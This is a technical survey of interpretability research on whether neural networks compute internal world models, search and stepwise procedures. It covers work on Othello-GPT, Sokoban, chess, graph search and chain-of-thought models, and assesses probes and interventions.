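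Probes alone could easily have suggested that the network replays the whole game, which it has too few layers to do. Nanda and colleagues decoded which discs the latest move had turned, with an F1 score (a measure that counts both missed and false detections) of about 97% in the later layers. When they removed this signal for one of the turned discs, the predicted moves mostly changed to fit a board where that disc had kept its colour, with an average error of 0.49, compared with 1.69 without the removal. A program that replayed games would compute the same variable, because the new disc and the turned discs are what distinguishes one board from the next. But the network has only eight layers, so it must get the variable in some other way for most of the game.

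### A board built from local rules

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's neurons reported in 2024 that the network seems to compute the board state using many independent rules, each covering a few squares. This resembles the bag of heuristics found in models doing arithmetic, except that many of Othello-GPT's rules produce an intermediate variable. The researchers could not rule out that the network also learns a single compact algorithm.

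Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name is in the list of moves. Attention in the first layer passes this information on. Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% after it.

Working out whose disc is on a square is harder. One neuron in the second layer appears to follow this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably all belong to the opponent. The rule is often right because a disc on A4 can trap the discs to its right. But the move might have been legal because of a line along the column or a diagonal, in which case B4 or C4 may still be "mine". When the rule was wrong, the probes still gave the right state of these squares, but only at later layers.

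The rule needs only the latest move and the occupied squares, both available after the first layer. It doesn't need the previous board, so the limit on replaying moves doesn't apply to it.

The researchers also applied a probe after every layer to track the estimate for each square. The estimates often rose and fell from one layer to the next, as they would if the network were adding up many rules that are usually right. Some of this movement may be measurement error, because the probe was trained on one late layer and may be less accurate on earlier ones.

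The second stage, from the board to the legal moves, is more orderly. A move is legal if the board contains one of a fixed set of patterns, such as an empty D3 with "yours" on D4 and "mine" on D5. There are 1,036 such patterns in total. The researchers found 610 neurons that are each active almost exactly when the board contains one of a small group of patterns that make the same move legal (F1 above 0.99). Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75% of all patterns, or 91% when the threshold was lowered to 0.9 and neurons for more than one move were included.

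Ablating these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by only 1.5% on average. Ablating them in the last layer raised it by 15%, so the neurons there reduce the probability of legal moves. The researchers suggest that this helps the network spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves, which is the best strategy when the training moves are random.

These pattern neurons aren't evidence against a compact rule, because a parallel procedure can look like a bag of rules here, as it can in addition. All 1,036 patterns follow from a single rule about trapped discs, applied to different squares, directions and line lengths. The rule about A4 is better evidence for heuristics because it is sometimes wrong and other rules have to correct it.

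### How far single neurons go

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the board, the latest move and the discs that move had turned. Each tree bases its prediction on the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether D4 is "yours". In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons in several layers with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its predictions were much worse when they removed the same neurons instead.

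They also tested whether a neuron matters specifically for the pattern its tree describes. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the move in positions where only that pattern made it legal and in positions where only the other did.

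| Outcome after switching off the neurons | Their own pattern | The other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own patterns. But in about 70% of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so something else in the network must support it. Single-neuron rules also leave more than half of the sixth layer's neurons unexplained. Some of these neurons may follow rules that take more than four questions to state, and others may work only in groups. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Maar that found "flip" circuits, which pass changes of ownership from one move to later ones and don't fit any single-neuron rule. Such circuits are closer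 to replaying the game, although the number of layers still limits how many changes can depend on one another.

### Boards that are easy to read and hard to edit

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Even a network with one layer and one attention head produced legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could decode the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the full network, but editing the board representation did not change the predicted moves in the expected way. A network with four layers and one head did use its board representation to predict moves.

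In the eight-layer network, Hazineh and colleagues' edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes were 99.5% accurate. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found almost the same accuracy, about 99.4%, in each of the last three layers. The board can still be decoded after the network has finished using it, as can the country in Merin's prompts about capital cities.

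The results also depend on the rules of the game. Brodjian and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the rules. In some versions, a player could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour without trapping anything. In others, trapped discs kept their colour. They scored edits from −1, if the predictions still matched the old board, to +1, if the predictions matched the new one.

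| Rules | Errors a linear probe removes, from the moves alone | Errors a linear probe removes, from the network | Edit with the linear probe | Edit with a learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79% | 97.5% | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Place next to own disc, discs turn | 89% | 95% | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Place next to own disc, no turning | 99% | 99% | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no turning | 100% | 100% | −0.95 | −0.93 |

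The learned map is a small network that takes a board and outputs activations, which replace the real ones at one layer.

The board that was easiest to decode was also the hardest to edit. With standard placement and no turning of pieces, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a square's colour depends only on its location. A linear probe can therefore decode colour perfectly even from an untrained network. The network does not need to represent colour separately from location, and the training data contains no information about what would happen if a square had the other colour.

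The results for the other version without turning are less clear, because legal moves there still depend on colour. The learned map failed when Brodjian and colleagues trained it on all stages of the game, but scored +0.86 when they trained it for a single move number. So the board could be edited, at least for single discs, even though the first attempts failed.

One proposed explanation is that a network keeps only the information about the past that affects its predictions. When the rules are complicated, there may be no simpler summary of the past moves than the board itself, while easy rules allow shortcuts. This is plausible, but the experiments covered only four sets of rules.

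### One board for several games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on equal mixtures of two games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board. A third keeps the standard rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

A probe trained on standard Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in either rule variant nearly as well as a probe trained on that variant. When the move names were scrambled, the probe directions were nearly perpendicular to those for standard Othello, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Rotating the directions once in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. The network therefore represents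 the board in a way that depends little on the move names or the exact rules.

A single board isn't enough for a network trained on this mixture, because the same opening may be legal in both standard Othello and the variant with fewer colour changes but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers that tracks which game is being played and affects the squares where the two boards disagree. They steered this circuit before any move had revealed the game, then measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the variant. The standard moves' share rose from 48% to 68% when they steered towards standard Othello and fell to 1% when they steered towards the variant. A shared board with a separate signal for the rules would be a sensible design, but the experiment doesn't show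 how the network computes the board.

### Replications and chess

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, error rates ranged from 34% to 77%. Earlier training on ordinary text usually didn't help.

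One study looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's, rather than probing for the board, and found that the models' features were highly similar. The study presents this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker. The comparison used the last layers, where accurate models must all encode the same legal moves, so we would expect similar features even if the models computed those moves differently. The study is a good replication of the finding that these models can predict legal moves, but it is less informative about the board.

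Karvonen (2024) trained a network on lists of moves from real chess games and decoded the board from it. Brodjian and colleagues report that editing the network's representation of the board led to moves that were legal on the edited board. So the result is not specific to Othello or to randomly generated games.

### Two openings, one board

Another kind of test ignores the activations and checks whether a network behaves as if it had the right states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that making legal moves is a weak test on its own. In its version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

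"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two better tests. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks that the network allows the same continuations after both. In Othello, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce the same board with white to move, so the network should allow the same moves after either one. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks that the network allows different continuations where the legal ones differ.

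The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues probed, did well on both tests. The version trained on championship games did badly. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it allowed different continuations. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, it soon made illegal moves, while the random-game network continued almost perfectly. The championship network had looked better when probed. Li and colleagues' best probe was wrong on 9.4% of its squares, compared with 1.7% for the random-game network and 26% for an untrained one.

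Vafa and colleagues found an even larger gap in networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained on random routes predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy, but the network passed the compression test for only half of the states. A network trained on shortest routes passed for 10% of states, with a probe accuracy of 91%. When random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%.

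The compression test is strict, since a pair of sequences fails if the network gives a continuation more than 1% probability after one sequence and less than 1% after the other. The championship network learned to predict the moves of strong players, so its probabilities for poor but legal moves may be close to 1%. This could explain some of its failures on the compression test, but not the illegal moves.

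The second challenge also applies to the network trained on random games. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a trained network carries over to new tasks. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games and examined its predictions for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and often give different labels to games with different boards. They scored the network on both, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

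Training on Othello moves did not help the transformer treat equal boards alike or tell different boards apart. It scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, the same as a network that started from random weights. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the other network. Training made four other architectures better at treating equal boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

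The networks tended not to distinguish between boards that have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to output the whole board, the boards they produced often had some squares wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* traces this tendency to the part of the training signal that strengthens features useful for predicting the very next move.

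These results are compatible with a linear probe reading 99.6% of squares correctly, because the probe can use any direction that encodes a square, while further training on a few examples favours the most prominent features. In the last layers, these probably concern legal moves. The limit on replaying moves may also contribute. A program that replays a game needs every square to be right, because it computes each board from the previous one. Othello-GPT mostly rebuilds the board from the list of moves after each move, so a wrong square that doesn't affect the current legal moves does little harm.

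## Search frontiers and plans

The board that researchers decoded from Othello-GPT is a position the players have already reached. If a network finds a path by searching, its activations should also temporarily represent some places it has not visited and may never need, including dead ends.

### What a search leaves behind

Suppose the task is to get from A to I in a tree where A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, C leads to F and G, D leads to H, and F leads to I. The only path is A, C, F, I. Breadth-first search finds it by exploring everything one step from A, then everything two steps away, and so on. The frontier is the set of nodes that the search has reached but not yet explored further.

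| Round | Frontier | Places in it that are not on the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C | B |
| 2 | D, E, F, G | D, E, G |
| 3 | H, I | H |

A probe might decode the final answer, which here is the first step, C, but a network could guess that correctly. A probe might also decode the plan, C, F, I. That would show that the network represents steps it has not taken yet, but not how it found them. Only the frontier contains places that the answer doesn't need. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which is generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best.

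To show breadth-first search, a probe has to find the dead ends in the right order. D, E and G should become readable together with F, one layer or time step after B and C. Decoding B and C is weak evidence, because the input lists the edges that leave A. Whether F is two steps from A depends on two edges together, so a linear probe can't compute it exactly if the network stores the edges separately. The probe could still make a rough prediction, because places without onward edges tend to be far from the start. It therefore needs the usual comparison with probes trained on the input and on an untrained network.

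In the matching intervention, erasing F from the places reached should leave the network with no basis for choosing between B and C, while erasing G should change nothing.

This test can miss a search that starts from the goal. Every node in a tree has a single parent, so such a search goes from I to F, then C, then A, and never reaches a dead end. Only the order in which the nodes appear can then distinguish it from a plan that appears all at once.

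### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a network that searches backwards. They trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network writes the path one node at a time. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

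In the first layer, attention copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so for the edge from C to F it copies C to the position of F. A linear probe for the whole edge at that position had an F1 score of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. Attention also copies the goal to the position where the network will write the next node.

Each later layer can then climb one level. Its head finds the edge leading to the current node and copies that edge's parent. In the small tree, the second layer would add F, the third C and the fourth A. With six layers, the model can climb at most five edges.

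Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether a head passes on only one node by replacing its output with its output on a different tree that has the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head does this, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly 100% of its performance, so the rest of the tree hardly affects what these heads contribute. A head that the network ignored would also pass this test. A more direct test would swap in a different node and check that the network then writes that node.

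When the goal is further away, the climb ends before it reaches the current node, so the network also climbs from other nodes, at positions that have no useful content of their own, such as commas, and then joins the pieces where they overlap. A linear probe after the fourth layer recovered these pieces with an F1 score of 93%, but the researchers had taken its labels from where the heads were reading, so it mainly confirmed what they had already inferred. Replacing the activations at these positions with ones from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four steps, almost none on paths of five and a large effect on longer ones. These pieces are the closest thing to a frontier in this network, because a climb from an arbitrary node often passes through nodes that aren't on the path.

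The last two layers also favour children of the current node that have children of their own, a rule that involves no search. At C in the small tree, this rule picks F over G, but at A it can't choose between B and C. The network therefore follows a procedure within its range and uses this heuristic to help beyond that range. The analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

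### Merging sets of reachable places

A network can search faster than one level per layer by joining what it has already found, as the networks that merged reshuffles did. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the next step towards a goal in directed graphs, where a place can have several parents. They propose that the network stores, for every place, a set of places reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. After one layer, A's set would contain B and C, and C's set would contain F and G. The next layer can then add F and G to A's set.

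The distance covered can double with each layer, so a probe designed to detect one step per layer would test for the wrong pattern. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across. Four layers would cover 4 steps at one step per layer, 16 by doubling and 81 by tripling.

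Saparov and colleagues altered single attention weights and the names of places on 2,000 inputs, rather than using probes, to find out which attention links mattered and what information each link depended on. They counted an input as explained if the links formed an unbroken chain of merges for every place on the path. The trained networks met this criterion on almost all inputs, and an untrained network did not. But the criterion covers only places on the path, so it doesn't check for the dead ends that the sets also contain if the account is right.

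Many merges joined smaller sets than they could have, which would explain why a network trained on problems requiring up to 12 steps of look-ahead also solved those requiring 13 and 14, but none requiring more.

With eight layers, a smaller share of training runs learned the task as the graphs grew, until almost none did. On graphs of up to 31 places, larger networks did not learn it more reliably. Letting the network write out its search didn't solve the problem. These networks were very small, and Saparov and colleagues leave open the possibility that much larger ones could learn to search.

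Part of the difficulty may lie in the training data. Ye and colleagues prove that a network learns the general algorithm from graphs within its range, while graphs beyond that range lead it to learn a heuristic based on how many edges each place has. In their experiments, networks trained only on graphs within range learned the exact algorithm. A probe for reachable places could therefore succeed on one network and fail on another with the same design but different training data.

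*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) suggests more specific targets for probes. In the transformer it analyses, different heads of the final layer collect the places from which the goal is within a certain distance, the places one step from the current one, and the places already visited. At A in the small tree, B and C are both one step away, but only C is within two steps of the goal. A probe for distance to the goal would test for look-ahead, whereas a probe for neighbours would mostly recover information already in the input.

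### Routes for boxes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error. The network runs its three layers three times before every move and keeps separate activations for each square, so researchers can probe one square at a time.

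Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, the player will next push a box off it. A second probe predicted the player's own steps. Both did far better than the same probes trained on the raw board, and their combined predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

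These are probes for a plan, because their labels come from what the network went on to do. If the network starts building a route and then drops it, the squares on that route have the label "never", so the probe learns to ignore them. The probe could therefore miss a frontier that the network clearly represents.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. At every step they added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route and the direction of travel at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. The controls used random directions of similar size.

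| Layer | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly control which route the network takes. Results for the random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so the size of the gap is less certain for boxes in the first two layers.

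Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used standard difficult levels instead. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They then changed the direction the probe read for one square and checked whether the next action followed. For box directions, it did in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success with any of the three alternative directions counted. For the player's direction, the rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%, although that probe had a respectable F1 score of 72%.

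The gap between 7% and more than 90% for the player's route probably comes as much from the test as from the network. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route in levels where both routes worked. Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single square in hard levels, where the activations for the other squares still encoded the old plan.

Both groups found that plans improve with time. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved steadily during those passes. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, the network gained computing time by walking in circles early in a level. Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during it. Making the network wait for six moves at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

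Plans that improve over time could come from a search, but also from the network gradually correcting a single plan. Bush and colleagues show examples in which routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and call this parallel bidirectional search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues did not find the network holding several plans at once, or any value it uses to compare them. They concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search explicitly.

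### Routes that grow and disappear

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the routes without a probe. The network has 32 channels per layer, each with one value per square, and many channels stand for a direction of movement. If the channel for "right" has a high value on a square, a box on that square will move right.

They first tested whether these channels' memory matters by erasing it from one move to the next, while leaving the channels' immediate response to the board intact. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing that of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

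The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time. From a box, they pass activation to the next square in the channel's direction, and from a target, they pass it in the opposite direction. Weaker weights add turns. At a wall or another obstacle, the activation becomes negative, and the same weights carry the negative value back along the route, which erases the route. If two routes cross the same square in different directions, the channels suppress each other until only one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon faded. When the researchers removed the weights between the two competing channels, both routes stayed active.

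This comes much closer to passing the frontier test than a probe score does. The network reaches squares it will not use, does so a few at a time, and drops them for a reason visible in the weights. This also partly answers the doubt from 2024, because two plans coexist for a while. It is less clear whether the network evaluates them. The activations don't measure route length, and the network tends to select short routes because their two ends meet first.

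Knowing the mechanism also allowed a prediction about new inputs. The network had trained on 10 by 10 grids. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, to keep longer routes stable, let it solve a 40 by 40 level.

The channels steered the network slightly better than the earlier probes. The movement channels succeeded 88.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they put weight on channels that only correlate with the route. The detailed analysis covers one network, in which 21 channels remain unexplained, but the main parts also appeared in four other networks.

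### Future moves in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, a transformer with one token position for each square of the board. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller version does not. In these puzzles the first move is good only because of what comes later, often a sacrifice that the opponent accepts.

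"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" probes the chess network Leela for the third move in a puzzle's solution, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The probe identified that move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The smaller network that fails these puzzles would have been a more informative baseline, because an untrained network has no chess knowledge. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line.

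The interventions are more convincing. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as altering one piece, that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected the smaller network. They then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, copying them at the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most influential other square, excluding the first move's target and the changed square.

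One attention head often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's, as expected if the later move informed the earlier one. Setting that attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing all 4,095 of the head's other weights.

These results are evidence that the network uses a plan, at least on hard puzzles. None of the interventions replaced the third move with a different one and predicted which first move should follow, so they show that information on that square matters but not that the network reasons from it as a player would. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test for search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their work and found evidence that Leela considers several alternative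 sequences of moves and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. A search frontier in chess would consist of such alternative sequences.

### Whole states in Sudoku and mazes

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small recurrent transformer that solves grid puzzles by updating its activations over 16 rounds. It updates a low-level state several times per cycle and a high-level state once per cycle. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removing probe directions did no more damage than removing random ones, but erasing or replacing a whole state had large effects.

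In Sudoku, erasing the high-level state in a single round lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points in the first round and 26 in the last. Moving a later high-level state into an earlier round slightly improved the answers, so the state seems to hold a solution that gets better over time. In 30-by-30 mazes, replacing the low-level state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fifth round on. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last round, when it lowered the share by 26 points. Probes would not have revealed this difference, because they predicted whether the path was valid with 96% accuracy from the high-level state and 92% from the low-level one.

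These probes decode a property of the finished answer, such as whether the path connects start and goal, rather than a plan or a search frontier. The whole-state swaps show where the solution is stored, but they don't show how the network found it, because a state from another maze should ruin the path whatever method produced it. The maze solutions had also largely settled after the first update, so any frontier would have to grow within that update, which these measurements don't cover.

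The researchers also tested a richer set of features, which they found with a sparse autoencoder. Removing its 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random ones. The solution seems to be spread widely over the activations, or at least over the features this method finds.

### Many candidates without breadth-first search

Some language models can reason without producing a word at each step, by feeding their activations back in as the next input. The developers of one such method, Coconut, suggested that each latent step can hold several lines of reasoning at once, so that a series of steps resembles breadth-first search.

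Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* They had an improved version of Coconut, built on GPT-2, take one to five latent steps. They then randomly sampled 100 text continuations and counted the different next steps. For comparison, they did the same after steps written in text.

| Steps taken | Different next steps: latent | Different next steps: text | Right answer in 100 tries: latent | Right answer in 100 tries: text |
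|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 82% | 62% |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 79% | 55% |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 76% | 48% |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 70% | 46% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 69% | 44% |

The latent steps leave many more possibilities open, but the number falls after the second step. Breadth-first search should accumulate candidates as it goes deeper, so Cui and colleagues conclude that the model prunes them early. The model also does not reliably pick the right candidate. After five steps, the most common of the 100 answers was right 39% of the time with latent steps and 44% with text.

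The decline is weaker evidence against breadth-first search than it seems, because a real frontier also shrinks when branches end, as it does in the last round of the small tree. The count is also an indirect measure of a frontier, because a model that is unsure about one calculation will give many different continuations when sampled at random, without having explored any of them.

On logic questions, the latent steps often made no difference. Coconut on a Llama model scored 99.4% both normally and after Cui and colleagues added heavy noise to the last latent step, and most of the methods they tried did about as well with no latent steps. A probe could therefore find many candidates in those steps that have no effect on the answer. Methods that train each latent step to match written reasoning relied on the steps more, but one of them, CoLaR, left only 3.2 different final answers open on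 the mathematics problems, compared with 15.8 for Coconut.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, reached a conclusion more favourable to search by decoding a model's answer probabilities at every latent step on multiple-choice questions. Probability first spread over the options and then concentrated on one, which the model later abandoned in 32% of cases, usually for the right answer. When they replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, the first phase became 54% shorter. This is consistent with a search that adapts to the difficulty of the question. But the probes decode only the probabilities of final answers, and a model that accumulated evidence for each option would also take longer to settle when the options are plausible. Distinguishing the two would require decoding the intermediate conclusions that led to an option the model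 later dropped.

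## Order, reuse and transfer as signs of stepwise computation

Suppose a probe decodes the carry into the hundreds column of 347 + 253, and switching that carry from 1 to 0 makes a network answer 500 instead of 600. The network uses the carry, but it may have found it by looking up 47 + 53 in a table of all pairs of two-digit numbers, which gives the ending 00 and the carry 1. It could then have looked up 3 + 2 with a carry of 1 in a second table, without ever adding the units or working out a carry into the tens.

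### Counting table entries

Counting the entries each method needs shows what the carry test leaves open:

| Method | Entries for numbers from 000 to 999 | Extra entries for a fourth column | Can switching the hundreds carry give 500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table of whole sums | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 | No |
| One table for the last two columns, one for the hundreds | 10,200 | 200 | Yes |
| A separate table for each column | 500 | 200 | Yes |
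| One column table, used for every column | 200 | 0 | Yes |

The separate tables need only 500 entries because nothing carries into the units. If switching the carry succeeds, that rules out the table of whole sums but none of the other three methods. Strictly speaking, those three are all procedures, since each has a step that uses the result of an earlier one. They differ in how much of the work they do in steps, which leads to three further tests.

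The first sign is order. If a network adds 47 + 53 column by column, the carry into the tens should become decodable before the carry into the hundreds. Changing the tens carry to 0 should also change the hundreds carry to 0, because 4 + 5 is only 9, but changing the hundreds carry should not affect the tens carry. A network that looks up the answer has no tens carry to change.

If a network reuses a single column table for every column, the parts that produce the tens carry also produce the hundreds carry, and damaging them should cause the same kind of error in both.

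Transfer concerns inputs longer or larger than any in training. If a network trained on sums of up to three digits reuses one addition table for every column, it needs no new entries for 4,347 + 1,253. The carry should still be decodable in this longer sum, and switching its value should still change the answer. A network with a separate table for each of the three columns has no table for the fourth.

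### Which quantities a model needs next

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for order in a small GPT-2-style network they trained only on synthetic school mathematics problems. Each problem defines quantities in shuffled sentences and asks for one of them. If a problem says that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2 and asks for Y, the shortest solution works out X and Y but not E. The network learned to write out such solutions, with all arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small.

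They stopped the text at a chosen point, added the name of a quantity, and trained a probe to answer one of six questions:

- Is the quantity necessary for the answer?
- Does it depend on a certain other quantity?
- Has the model already computed it?
- What is its value?
- Could the next sentence compute it?
- Is it both ready and necessary?

The probe was a linear classifier on the last layer plus a small trainable adjustment to the input embeddings, which was needed because the text ended in an unfamiliar way. It did much better on the trained network than on an untrained copy. The questions about computed quantities and their values are the least informative, because the written solution already contains those values. The question of which quantities are necessary is more informative, because the probe could identify them before the network had written any of the solution. It was right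 99.6% of the time on problems with 21 operations, the maximum in training, and 95.5% of the time on problems with 32.

The probe's mistakes also matched the network's. When the network included an unnecessary step, the probe correctly labeled the quantity computed in that step as unnecessary in only 17% to 49% of cases, compared with an accuracy of about 90% or higher over all quantities.

In a 20-layer version, probes on early layers could identify necessary quantities close to the question, but quantities further away became decodable only in deeper layers. We would expect this if the network traced the dependencies back from the question. Depth also mattered for accuracy. On problems with 32 operations, a network with 20 narrow layers got 87% right, while one with four wide layers and about twice as many weights got 27%.

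However, the architecture alone can make variables appear in order across layers. A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so anything that combines more information tends to appear later, whatever method the network uses. Distant quantities are also harder to identify, and a probe may need evidence from more layers to find them. Ye and colleagues caution that one layer may carry out several steps. In Darade and Thorat's base-conversion networks, the steps of the formula became decodable in a plausible order, but at a position that passed none of them to the output.

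Interventions would help test whether the network works backwards, but Ye and colleagues didn't make any. If it does, erasing one necessary quantity from its activations should also remove the quantities needed only for that one. Comparing variables that are about equally hard for a probe to compute, such as the carries into different columns, would also help, because a consistent order among them is harder to explain by difficulty.

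The predicted order also has to follow from the proposed procedure, which may not be the textbook one. The addition networks studied by Quirke, Neo and Barez can mark the tens column as uncertain before they receive the units digits, so looking for carries strictly from right to left would miss the networks' procedure.

### Sub-answers in written reasoning

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) compares when each sub-answer becomes decodable with the earliest point the model could have worked it out. In the hardest problems, a language model reads something like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2" and has to give A. It first writes out its reasoning (C = 3, then B = 5, then A = 6) in a format set by three examples in the prompt.

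They trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position, on 10,000 problems. No sum such as 1 + 2 appeared in both the training and test problems, so the probes couldn't score well by memorising sums. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Variable | Steps needed | Best accuracy before the written reasoning | Probe first exceeds 90% as the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | C = 3 |
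| B | 2 | 22.6% | B = 5 |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | A = 6 |

The model could have computed all three values by the end of the question, but the probes could reliably decode them only a few tokens before the model wrote them. The order C, B, A is weak evidence because the examples in the prompt determined it. The delay is more informative because it suggests that the model doesn't solve the problem before writing the reasoning. But the delay was measured with linear probes, which could have missed a value stored in some other form. The partial score for C also suggests that the model had sometimes already started on the easiest step.

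Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether each step depends on the one before. In a two-step problem such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, they replaced the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from another problem, and checked whether the model switched to the other problem's result. The value the model generated for B depended on the line "B = 2 + 3" that it had just generated, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. Similarly, the line "A = 1 + 5" depended on the generated "B = 5".

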